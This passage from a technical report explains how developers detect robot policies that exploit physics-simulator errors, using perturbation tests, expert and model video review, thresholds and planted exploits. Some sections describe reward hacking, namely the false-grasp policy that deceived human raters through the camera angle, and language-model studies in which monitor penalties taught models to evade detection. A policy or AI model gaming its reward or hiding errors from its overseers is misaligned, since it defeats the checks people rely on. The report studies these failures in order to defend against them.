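Training with randomization removes many of the exploits that a perturbation test could catch. An exploit that works at only one friction coefficient earns little reward when the coefficient changes in every episode. Exploits that work across the whole range still earn full reward. A flat curve inside the training range is therefore expected and is poor evidence that the policy is sound.

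The developer needs values that training didn't cover. Jayanti, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *HIGenNTO*, trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid to climb stairs, sit on chairs and carry boxes. Their randomization ranges suggest these tests:

| Quantity | Training range | Possible test value |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's static friction | 0.3 to 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Object's friction | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.7 |
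| Object's mass | 1 to 4 times the original | 0.9 times |
| Center of mass, forward or back | Up to 2.5 cm | 3.5 cm |
| Joint sensor offset | Up to 0.01 radians | 0.015 radians |
| Control delay | Not listed | 10 ms |
| Motor strength | Not listed | 90% |

The last two are especially useful because training left them fixed, so even a change within the measurement uncertainty is new to the policy. The lighter object and the better grip should make carrying easier, so a sharp drop in performance there would be suspicious.

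By contrast, Truong and colleagues trained their pendulum policy with delays of 5 to 10 ms, so their results at 10 ms don't show that it tolerates delays outside its training range. Their range for the arm's damping extends from 68% below the measured value to only 6% above it, so a measurement that was slightly too low would put the real arm outside the training range.

Acosta and colleagues wrote in 2021 that developers rarely randomized contact parameters other than friction. Randomizing restitution has since become more common. Jayanti and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both vary it, so testers may no longer be able to assume that it was fixed during training.

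Sound policies also fail far outside their training range. *HLO-AMP* (2026) tested a box-carrying policy under such conditions. Success stayed at 98% of its normal level with pushes three times as strong. It fell to 87–99% when box sizes changed by 15%, and to 65–75% when they changed by 30%. Tripling the range of masses halved success, which the paper attributes to the limits of the robot's motors. These declines are gradual and have ordinary explanations, unlike the ball's sudden changes.

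A worst-case search can also find weaknesses inside the training range. Shi and colleagues trained a policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons, but an attacker limited to 100 newtons still made it fail. The random pushes had rarely produced the most damaging sequences.

### Do the curves predict hardware results?

Muratore and colleagues compared robustness curves with hardware results for policies that transferred well and policies that didn't. The tasks were centering a ball on a tilting plate and balancing a pole on a cart. They trained some policies with randomized parameters and others in a single simulator with the manufacturer's values. For each parameter value, they ran 360 simulated rollouts.

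The policies trained in a single simulator were more sensitive to changes in the ball's mass, friction and delay than those trained with randomization. The single-simulator policies had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed all but 2 trials with the ball and every trial with the pole. The policies trained with randomization mostly worked on the real machines.

A fourth curve, for the radius of a motor's gear, was equally flat for every policy. A developer who had tested only that parameter would have seen no difference between the policies that worked and those that didn't. The experiment also doesn't show whether the failed policies had exploited an error or were just fragile.

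Wu and colleagues compared four walking policies in MuJoCo by recording the hardest terrain each could cross at different friction coefficients. Their own policy did best at every coefficient. It also did best of the four on real tile stairs, which had a coefficient of 0.38. That is below the training minimum of 0.5, so the stairs tested performance outside the training range.

Truong and colleagues' pendulum stayed within 10° of upright for 99.5% of a 338-second recording on the real moving board. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 92.0% to 95.8% in similar simulations, which is the share of successful episodes, not of time spent upright. The real board also moved less severely, and the sensor measured the pendulum's angle relative to the board instead of true vertical. The recording shows that this policy works on hardware, but without a fragile policy for comparison, we can't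 tell from it how well the curves predict failure.

### Classes caught and missed

| Class of exploit | Caught if | Missed if |
|---|---|---|
| Integration error | A small change in mass or speed upsets the timing that produces the extra energy | Fast motion gains energy at every mass |
| Contact-solver error | A slightly heavier ball hits a board that the original ball passed through | The engine throws an object whatever it weighs |
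| Friction error | The gait needs more friction than the measured range allows | Diagonal pushes get extra grip at every coefficient |
| Impossible actuation | The policy needs the simulated motor's full strength, and the developer reduces it | The motor has no speed limit at any strength |
| Error in the robot or scene description | The range is centered on a separately measured mass | A collision shape is wrong, and the test changes only masses |
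| Missing physics | The missing effect is a delay or sensor offset that the developer can add | The model has no parameter for backlash, heat or damage |

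## Review of rollout videos by experts and by models

In a video review, people or AI models watch recorded rollouts and mark any motion that looks physically impossible. For example, if an object sticks to an open gripper at every mass and friction coefficient, the policy can pass a perturbation test, but a person watching the video may notice the sticking within seconds.

### Possible, successful and natural

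Reviewers have to judge whether a motion is physically possible, which is a separate question from whether the robot did its task or whether the motion looks natural.

| Rollout | Physically possible | Succeeds | Looks natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gripper drops a cup | Yes | No | Yes |
| One of Sims's tall creatures scores by falling over | Yes | Yes | No |
| PhysX throws a can out of a basket and it lands back inside | No | Yes | No |
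| A robot jumps with more torque than its motors have | No | Yes | Yes |

If the developer asks only whether a rollout looks right, reviewers may reject the falling creature and accept the jump. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked three separate questions about each of 60 full videos of six RoboTwin tasks: whether anything moved implausibly, whether the robot acted sensibly, and whether it completed the task. The answers about task completion matched the benchmark's own success check for 59 of the 60 videos.

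### A protocol

1. Choose the clips. Take failures, ordinary successes and the highest-scoring runs, where an exploit is most likely to appear. If an exploit occurs in 5% of ordinary successes, a random sample of 20 will contain no example of it 36% of the time. With 60 clips, the figure is 5%.
2. Add controls. Include clips with a known artifact and clips of fast but ordinary motion, to measure how often the reviewers miss an artifact or raise a false alarm.
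3. Hide the source. Remove the policy's name, its score and any detector flags, and shuffle the clips.
4. Show each clip from two angles about 90° apart, at normal speed and in slow motion. Reviewers need the normal speed to judge falls, because everything falls too slowly in slow motion.
5. Record a first verdict, then add overlays. Arrows can show the contact forces, and outlines can show the collision shapes. An arrow between surfaces that aren't touching suggests a false contact. The outlines would reveal the solid block in the handle of a mug.
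6. Have each reviewer judge alone and note the time and the object. Let them discuss the clips afterward, but keep the original verdicts.
7. Use a controlled rerun to find out whether a suspicious event decided the outcome.

Zhou and colleagues followed several of these steps when they tested SimuGuard on the can task. Five robotics engineers watched 60 clips in random order without knowing where they came from. Forty clips centered on an event the detector had flagged. The other 20 were hard negatives, which showed either the fastest object motion in an episode without an event or an early flag that the detector had not confirmed. The engineers each rated the clips alone, then settled disagreements by discussion.

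The reviewers judged 37 of the 40 flagged clips physically implausible and none of the 20 hard negatives, so they didn't mistake fast motion for impossible motion. But with only 20 negatives, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. They also judged that the robot had been acting sensibly before 38 of the 40 events, which supports blaming the simulator for what followed.

The task was easier than a normal review because the clips were short and most of the artifacts were violent. Zhou and colleagues report only the labels the engineers agreed on after discussion, so we don't know how well one engineer would have done alone.

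Their later review of RoboLab and RoboDojo is weaker evidence. One team member watched 400 episodes and answered a different question for flagged and unflagged ones, so the reviewer presumably knew which were which. The reviewer found one missed artifact in 200 unflagged episodes. The true number may be higher, since the reviewer could have overlooked other artifacts that the detector missed.

### Events between two frames

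A video at 25 frames per second shows one image every 40 ms, or every ten 4 ms timesteps. PhysX throws the can in a single timestep, which falls between two frames. At 22 m/s, the can travels 88 cm between frames. One image shows it in the basket and the next shows it outside or not at all, so the reviewer can see that something went wrong but not what caused it.

To see what happened between video frames, the developer has to render the scene again from the saved positions at every timestep, because slowing down the finished video doesn't add the missing images. This gives 250 images per simulated second, which take ten seconds to play at 25 frames per second. A 44-second rollout would take more than seven minutes to watch, so it makes sense to re-render only around suspicious moments.

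Even then, the images would show when the can started to move but not why. The false overlap exists only in the engine's contact data, while the images show a gap between the two parts. Drawing the reported contact makes the error visible.

Frame rate can also hide a vibration completely. If a foot vibrates 25 times a second, a video at 25 frames per second shows it at the same point in every cycle. The robot then seems to glide across the floor on still feet. Rendering at a different frame rate would reveal the movement.

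### What people notice

Computer animators have studied how much physical error viewers accept, because games can save computing time on details nobody notices. In *Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations*, O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues showed people a moving ball hitting a stationary one. The viewers pressed one button if the collision looked natural and another if it looked distorted.

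The experiment used a staircase procedure. One series of trials started with a correct collision and increased the error until the viewer objected, then reduced it until the viewer accepted the collision again, and kept alternating in this way. Another series started with an obvious error and reduced it first. Each series ended after eight reversals, and the average error size at the last four gave the threshold, the size of error that the viewer accepted half the time.

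Viewers accepted an average delay of 60 ms between the impact and the response, which is 15 timesteps of 4 ms. O'Sullivan and colleagues fitted bell-shaped curves to their thresholds, which amounts to this formula:

chance of acceptance = (1/2)^((error / threshold)²)

The curves imply that a collision would look natural 84% of the time with a 30 ms delay, 50% with 60 ms and 6% with 120 ms. With a delay of one 4 ms timestep, it would look natural more than 99% of the time. The curves apply only to simple collisions like the ones tested.

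Viewers also tolerated errors in how fast an object spun more than errors in how fast it traveled. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite earlier findings that people notice fewer bad collisions away from where they are looking or among many similar objects, and that a random spin can hide a bad collision. Reviewers should therefore watch a cluttered scene several times, following a different object each time.

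Most physics exploits add speed, so it would be useful to know whether people notice added speed more easily than lost speed. The answer depends on what is moving:

- After a collision between balls, O'Sullivan and colleagues found that viewers accepted an increase in speed more readily than a decrease.
- For a ball thrown by an animated person, Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations*, found that viewers tolerated large increases but not shortened underarm throws. When a ramp launched the ball instead, viewers tolerated decreases better than increases.
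- For a jumping person, Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, found that added acceleration was easier to detect than added deceleration. Errors in horizontal speed were also easier to detect than errors in vertical speed.

A robot arm is a machine but moves somewhat like a person, so it's unclear which pattern applies. The robot's appearance may matter too. In *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors* (2008), Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard found that viewers were more sensitive to some errors when the character looked more human. A reviewer might therefore spot an error in a humanoid's jump but miss the same error in a box's jump.

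Vicovaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which viewers missed significant changes in the angular momentum of people in midair, so a reviewer could easily miss a policy that turns a robot in flight without anything to push against. The paper also describes students who made basic mistakes in written physics problems but did well when they watched animations of the same kinds of events. This is a reason to show reviewers the motion as well as graphs of it.

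### The false grasp

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare pairs of short video clips of simulated robots, and trained policies to produce the behavior that people preferred. In a grasping task, the policy placed the robot's hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

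The policy exploited the camera angle. Nothing in the motion was impossible, so this wasn't a physics exploit. O'Sullivan and colleagues measured a similar effect with their colliding balls. In some trials, the second ball started to move before the first one reached it. When the researchers turned the view by almost 90° so that one ball hid the gap, viewers accepted far larger gaps.

The protocol specifies two camera angles because a single view can make a gap look much smaller than it is. If a finger is 2 cm from an object and the camera's line of sight is 10° off the line between them, the gap appears only 3.5 mm wide. With two cameras at right angles, at least one shows the gap as 1.4 cm or wider, whatever the gap's direction, unless something blocks the view.

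The false grasp also shows the risk of using reviewers' verdicts as a reward. The policy may learn to hide its errors from the review camera, just as it can learn to exploit a second engine used in training. The final review should include camera angles that were not used for training or selection.

### Review by vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, could review far more rollouts than people can. Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WorldPhy*, tested how well such models judge robot videos. The videos came from world models, which are neural networks that generate a video of what happens next from a starting image and an instruction. They did not come from physics engines, so only some of the errors are relevant here:

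| Physical dimension | Example of a violation | Can a rigid-body engine cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Entities and identity | A second apple appears | No |
| Shape and material | A rigid finger changes thickness | No |
| Connections and joints | A joint bends past its range | Yes, with a soft joint limit |
| Impenetrability | A hand passes through an object | Yes |
| Contact and interaction | A cup moves with a gripper that isn't holding it | Yes, by sticking |
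| Support and motion | An object hovers or suddenly accelerates | Yes, for example by ejection |

A seventh dimension covers whether the video follows the instruction. Four annotators with robotics experience gave each video a pass or fail on every dimension. After filtering, Chu and colleagues had more than 12,000 ratings and used most of them to train a reviewer called WorldPhyReward. They held back 1,400 ratings of 200 videos as a test. The annotators marked a violation in 610 of those ratings.

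The published accuracy and F1 scores imply approximately these results:

| Model | Violations caught | False alarms on acceptable ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% | 13% |
| WorldPhyReward | 57% | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra's overall accuracy of 67% understates how much it missed. A reviewer that passed every video on every dimension would score 56%, because most of the ratings are passes. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 48%, but the test counted about a quarter of its responses as wrong because it couldn't read their format.

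Chu and colleagues suggest that general models miss violations that are brief or occupy a small part of the image. In one of their examples, GPT and Gemini both missed a subtle violation that WorldPhyReward located. WorldPhyReward also tended to miss subtle errors at first. Doubling the weight of violations in training raised its accuracy from 67% to 74%.

The model may be less accurate on physics-engine rollouts. Among the six physical dimensions, it was least accurate on contact and support, the two that correspond most closely to sticking and ejection. It also processes only about five frames per second, or one for every 50 timesteps of 4 ms, at a resolution of 640 by 480. If the image covers a scene one meter wide, a 2 mm overlap is about one pixel across. Developers should first test such a model on control clips from the same simulator. Until then, they can use its flags to pick episodes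 to review, but a pass is only weak evidence that the physics was sound.

### Giving the reviewer more than a picture

An AI reviewer can work without video. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), a language model designed arrangements of solar panels by repeatedly rewriting the program that generated them. A simulator scored each design by how much energy it would collect in a day.

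The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in the air. A coding agent, Google's Antigravity, identified the problem and proposed a new scoring rule. Under this rule, a design loses most of its score unless every panel touches the ground or connects to it through a chain of panels that share corners.

The next search found a different exploit, with overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimeter wide. The simulator traced light in discrete steps and missed some solid surfaces where the gaps between panels were tiny, so light passed through panels that should have cast a shadow. After further corrections, the best design collected 2.9% more energy than an earlier human design with the same panel area.

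Floating panels are easy to see in a picture, but the gaps are hard to spot. If an image 1,000 pixels wide shows the whole 20-meter structure, each pixel covers 2 cm. Finding the gaps therefore required the design data or the simulator's calculations. For robot rollouts, an AI reviewer could similarly read the saved positions, contacts and forces alongside the video.

The study doesn't show how reliable such a reviewer would be. A human expert worked with the agent, and Brenner and colleagues don't report how many exploits each would have found alone or how many they both missed. The designs were also static, whereas a robot's error may last a few milliseconds. But the study's cycle of searching, reviewing, patching and searching again would suit robot training, because removing one exploit can lead a policy to another.

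### Classes caught and missed

A video shows positions, and very different forces can produce the same positions. An arm holding a box motionless looks the same whether its shoulder supplies 1 N·m or 9.8 N·m. A reviewer also can't tell from video how much torque a fast-moving knee can supply, so judging a strong push-off requires a torque audit.

Small energy errors are invisible in video because they hardly change the motion. The 0.03 J added by MuJoCo's floor would lift a 15 kg robot by 0.2 mm, or raise its speed from 1 m/s to 1.002 m/s. The 2.4 J that PhysX adds to a 10 g can is obvious because the can is so light.

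| Class of exploit | Caught if | Missed if |
|---|---|---|
| Integration error | A limb spins faster and faster with nothing driving it | The extra energy makes the robot only slightly faster |
| Contact-solver error | An object shoots out of a container or passes through a wall | The floor gives each footstep a small push |
| Friction error | A plate hangs from the side of one finger | The feet grip slightly too well |
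| Impossible actuation | A robot accelerates through the air with nothing to push against | A motor exceeds its real torque in a normal-looking stride |
| Error in the robot or scene description | An overlay shows the gripper pressing on a block that should be air | A box has the wrong mass |
| Missing physics | An engineer sees the feet slam down harder than the real gearbox could survive | The model leaves out backlash, heat or slight flexing |

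## Setting thresholds and combining the checks

The checks produce joules, millimeters, success rates and reviewers' verdicts. The developer has to turn these into a decision:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| No alarm, or a harmless explanation for every alarm | Go on to hardware |
| The simulator has an error, but the policy succeeds without it | Repair the simulator and keep the policy |
| The policy succeeds only with the error | Repair the simulator and retrain |
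| Nobody finds an error, but the policy fails within the measured range of mass, friction or delay | Retrain for robustness |

### Thresholds from sound motions

A threshold has to let ordinary motion through. The developer can start with controllers that already work on the real robot and record them walking, turning, braking hard and falling. Falls are useful because they look violent but obey physics. The same measurements on known exploits show how many of them a threshold would catch. For the energy that the floor adds at each footfall, averaged over a policy's rollouts, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

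| Alarm above | False alarms among 40 sound policies | Catches among 40 exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 J | 9 | 38 |
| 0.3 J | 2 | 33 |
| 1 J | 0 | 17 |

A threshold of 0.3 J gives a 5% false alarm rate here, but with only 40 sound policies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Error rates also look too low when they are measured on the same examples used to choose the threshold, so the developer should choose the threshold on half of the examples and measure its error rates on the other half.

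The 5% false-alarm rate has to apply to whole policies. If 5% of sound rollouts set off an alarm, and one alarm in 200 rollouts is enough to flag a policy, the check will flag practically every sound policy. Flagging only policies with more than 20 alarms would be safer, since 20 is about three standard deviations above the 10 expected from a sound policy.

The examples should also include a robot that does nothing. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained policies in nine versions of a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts a robot's next state, and scored the policies in a MuJoCo model using a measure fixed in advance. The two most damaged versions ranked third and fourth because their policies stood still and never fell. Singh later added a score for following speed commands, on which standing still earns 0.069 and a published walking policy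 earns 0.942. Before using the MuJoCo model to judge other policies, Singh had tested the model by requiring the published policy to walk in it. The policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

### Planted exploits

If a check raises no alarm on 100 policies, there may have been nothing to find, or it may have missed 20 exploits. A script that reads the wrong column of the log would give the same result. Until someone runs the check on a known exploit, its miss rate is unknown. The developer can create known exploits by damaging the simulator on purpose:

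| Class of exploit | Planted error |
|---|---|
| Integration error | Make the timestep five times longer |
| Contact-solver error | Stop the contact solver after one iteration |
| Friction error | Raise the friction coefficient from 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Impossible actuation | Let the motors keep their full torque at any speed |
| Error in the robot or scene description | Halve the mass of a box |
| Missing physics | Remove the motor delay |

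The developer trains a policy in each damaged simulator, then runs it in the undamaged one. A policy that succeeds only in the damaged simulator is a planted exploit, and the check should catch it. If the check flags a policy that succeeds in both, that is a false alarm. Inserting a false overlap into a recorded log is quicker, but it tests only whether the check can detect that one event, and a trained policy may spread the same advantage over hundreds of small pushes.

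*MobileCybench* (2026), a software-security benchmark, replayed 24 known exploits against its own checks, which caught 19. More checks or more test data could have caught four of the other five. The last needed a live victim to open the attacker's file. This result measures coverage of known exploits only, and tests with planted physics exploits have the same limit. If a check catches all 20 planted exploits, its miss rate for exploits of that kind could still be as high as 14%, and its miss rate for other kinds is unknown.

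Planting an opportunity to cheat also makes it possible to check which alarms are correct. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites an argument by Roth and colleagues that a planted opportunity lets cheating be verified exactly, whereas an audit after the fact has its own error rate.

### Combining six checks

If six independent checks each have a 5% false alarm rate, a sound policy passes all of them with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so about 26% of sound policies set off at least one alarm. That figure would be 5% if the false alarms always coincided and 30% if they never did. Lowering each check's false alarm rate to 0.85% would reduce the 26% to 5%, but the stricter thresholds would miss more exploits. Requiring two alarms would flag only about 3% of sound policies, but it would miss any exploit that only one check can detect, such as one that relies on a simulated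 motor being too strong at high speed.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 policies are sound and 200 are exploits, and the six checks together flag 180 of the exploits (90%) and 212 of the sound policies. The developer can reject every flagged policy or investigate each one. Suppose an investigation clears 90% of the flagged sound policies and wrongly clears 5% of the flagged exploits.

| Rule | Sound policies that reach hardware | Exploits that reach hardware | Investigations |
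|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at any alarm | 588 | 20 | 0 |
| Investigate each alarm | 779 | 29 | 392 |

Investigating saves 191 sound policies but lets through 9 more exploits than stopping does. If an investigation takes half a day and needlessly retraining a sound policy takes two days, investigating takes less work overall as long as an exploit on hardware causes less than about 21 days of work. That is probably true for a small robot on a tether, but stopping may be better for a large humanoid near people.

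Developers don't always need to investigate flagged episodes. Zhou and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest success rates a policy could have by counting all flagged episodes as failures, then as successes. For LingBot-VA on the five container tasks, these rates are 75.8% and 98.5%. If the detector missed nothing important, a developer who requires 70% could accept the policy without investigating any flagged episodes, while one who requires 80% would have to look further.

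### From cheap checks to expensive ones

The cheapest checks should usually come first:

1. Read motor limits, energy, penetration depth and contact force from logged rollouts. This takes a few minutes of computing.
2. Run new rollouts with finer timesteps and with different masses, friction coefficients and delays.
3. Match the robot in a second physics engine, which may take days.
4. Do controlled reruns and expert reviews, which take people's time for every event.

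If these stages take 1, 4, 24 and 40 hours, finding an exploit that shows up in the logs takes one hour in this order and 69 hours in reverse. The first two stages are still worth finishing after an alarm, because the checks that a policy passes help to identify the cause. Anyone can also watch a few videos on the first day, since that takes only minutes.

### A quadruped that runs too fast

Suppose a 15 kg quadruped has to run at 3 m/s for 20 seconds. The manufacturer's controller reaches only 2.4 m/s. A new policy averages 3.5 m/s and succeeds in 97% of rollouts, which may simply mean that it is a better controller.

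| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Motor limits | Every torque is within the envelope, and the motors deliver 92 W in total | The motors aren't too strong |
| Energy of the whole robot | No alarm | Losses may hide a gain |
| Energy at each footfall | The floor adds 4 J, and the threshold is 0.3 J | The extra energy comes from contact |
| Penetration depth | The feet sink 6 mm, compared with 1 mm under the manufacturer's controller | The contact solver isn't holding the feet up |
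| Timestep of 1 ms instead of 2 ms | The floor adds almost 8 J, and success falls to 60% | The integrator isn't the cause, because its error would shrink |
| Measured ranges of mass, friction and delay | Success stays between 93% and 97% | The mass and friction coefficient aren't the cause |
| MuJoCo | The policy runs at 2.3 m/s, and the manufacturer's controller still reaches 2.4 m/s | The engines match well, and the extra speed depends on the training engine |

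At three strides a second, the four feet land 12 times a second, so the floor adds 48 W to the motors' 92 W. If the robot loses the same energy per meter at any speed, removing the floor's share would slow it to 3.5 × 92/140, or 2.3 m/s, which matches its speed in MuJoCo.

In the logged exploit, the contact solver stops after four iterations, too few to support a heavy trunk on a light foot, so the foot sinks 6 mm over several timesteps. When the leg unloads, the engine removes the overlap in one 2 ms timestep and throws the foot upward at 3 m/s. With a 1 ms timestep, the foot sinks only 4 mm but leaves at 4 m/s.

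These pushes are too small and frequent to test with a rerun that changes a single event, so the developer raises the solver's limit to 50 iterations for whole rollouts and lets the policy react. The feet now sink less than 1 mm, and success falls from 97% to 2%. An engineer who checks the original videos against arrows showing the contact forces sees the feet leave the floor before the legs push off. A policy retrained with 50 iterations reaches 2.5 m/s and never uses the push. The original policy therefore exploited the contact solver, and the developer has to run all the checks again on the new one. The developer may also have to accept that this robot can't run at 3 m/s.

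A different pattern of results would have suggested a different cause. An alarm from only the motor-limit check suggests that the policy relies on actuation the real motors can't produce. If the policy fails only when friction or mass is set to its measured value, that suggests the simulator's original value was wrong. Energy that appears while a leg swings freely, and shrinks as the timestep is reduced, suggests an integrator error. Even if the robot had passed every check, its speed could still have come from physics missing from the simulator, such as gearbox breakage, or from an error that both engines share.

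### When a check becomes part of training

The developer could also have penalized the energy from the floor during training, or ended an episode whenever a foot sank more than 2 mm. Either change would probably remove this exploit, but a low reading on the finished policy would then be weaker evidence that it is free of exploits, as with any measure used in training.

Preventing exploits early can speed up learning and sometimes improve the final result. Zeulner, Crämer and colleagues (2025) trained a robot hand in MuJoCo for *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World*. At first, some policies exploited the piano's soft contacts by forcing the fingertips inside it. A reward for touching the piano only with the fingertips made learning much faster early on, though policies trained without it eventually learned the same technique and reached the same score. In the peg-insertion experiments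 by Tang and colleagues, rules against overlap also raised the final success rate.

Stopping rules can also help training. Dharna and colleagues explain that if a simulated robot walks well for ten seconds, then falls and thrashes on the ground, the training algorithm may penalize the good steps for what came after them. Stopping at the fall prevents this, but it also hides what the robot would have done next, such as sliding along on its hips.

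A penalty that outweighs the task reward can teach a policy to end episodes early. In one experiment, Singh penalized a policy for entering states where the learned simulator's five predictions disagreed. The penalty was larger than the reward for walking, so every extra timestep lowered the score. Over 2,000 updates, the average episode shrank from 228 steps to 1.

Fixing one exploit can also lead to the next, as in the solar-panel search by Brenner and colleagues. In early versions of the hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the playing area and penalized leaving it, and the agents then discovered the ramp and box exploits.

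The most direct experiments on using detectors as training penalties use language models. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that stronger penalties reduced cheating more but also led to more evasion. Detectors with random errors worked at least as well as real detectors that were equally or more accurate before training, because a model can learn to exploit predictable errors. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports that training runs with identical settings ended with equally low detector readings, although some hardly cheated and others almost always did. A robot policy can't use persuasive text to evade an energy audit, but physics checks also have predictable errors. For example, a depth limit always misses an object that sticks to the gripper without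 overlapping it.

The remedy is to keep some checks out of training. For the quadruped, the developer could train with realistic motor limits and a penalty on penetration depth, and reserve the footfall energy check, the second engine and the expert review for evaluation. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) give similar advice for simulated traffic, and interpret the scores used to steer drivers alongside separate measures of physical plausibility.

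Held-out checks also become less reliable with repeated use. If the developer retrains until a policy passes, and each new version is an exploit with a 10% chance of escaping the checks, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten versions will pass. The developer should therefore reserve at least one check for the final candidate.

Repairing the simulator avoids much of this trade-off. In Zeulner and colleagues' first piano model, a finger pressing sideways could trigger the neighboring key, which doesn't happen on the real piano, so they added thin barriers between the white keys. The score for pressing the right keys and avoiding wrong ones stayed at 0.946 in simulation but rose from 0.840 to 0.881 on the real piano. No check became part of the reward, so all of them remained available for testing. When a repair isn't possible, penalizing an easy-to-compute measure is usually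 worth losing it as an independent test, unless it is the only check that can detect that class of exploit.

### What a simulation standard asks for

Engineers in other fields also have to decide when to trust a simulation. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grew partly out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It has 43 requirements, most of them for written records. It separates verification, which checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks whether the program's results match the real system.

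| What NASA asks for | What the checks supply | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Finer timesteps, other integrators and energy audits | Tests of the developer's own code after every change |
| Validation | Measured masses, friction and motor limits | Measurements of the real robot performing the task |
| Sensitivity analysis | Perturbation tests | Many combinations of parameters |
| Uncertainty | Measured ranges | An error range for the predicted result |
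| Technical review, if one takes place | Experts' verdicts on rollouts | A review of the data and the simulator |
| Records | Thresholds and logs | A list of known defects, from discovery to repair |

The standard rates factors such as verification and validation from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4, but it doesn't set a minimum, so the developer has to choose the required levels and record them. NASA also advises against combining the ratings. A simulator with a 4 for verification and a 1 for validation would average 2.5, which would hide the lack of real measurements.

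A second engine counts toward validation only if it models reality more accurately than the first and has itself met the conditions for the level in question. Agreement between two ordinary engines therefore does not count.

NASA requires anyone who uses a simulation outside the conditions in which it has been validated to attach a warning that states the limit, how far the simulation exceeded it and the likely consequences. This rule is especially relevant to physics exploits because training can easily push a policy outside those conditions. In Singh's learned simulators, the failed policies' states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the published walking policy. For the quadruped, measurements of the manufacturer's controller could validate the simulator only up to 2.4 m/s, so the result at 3.5 m/s would have needed a warning even before anyone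 found the exploit.
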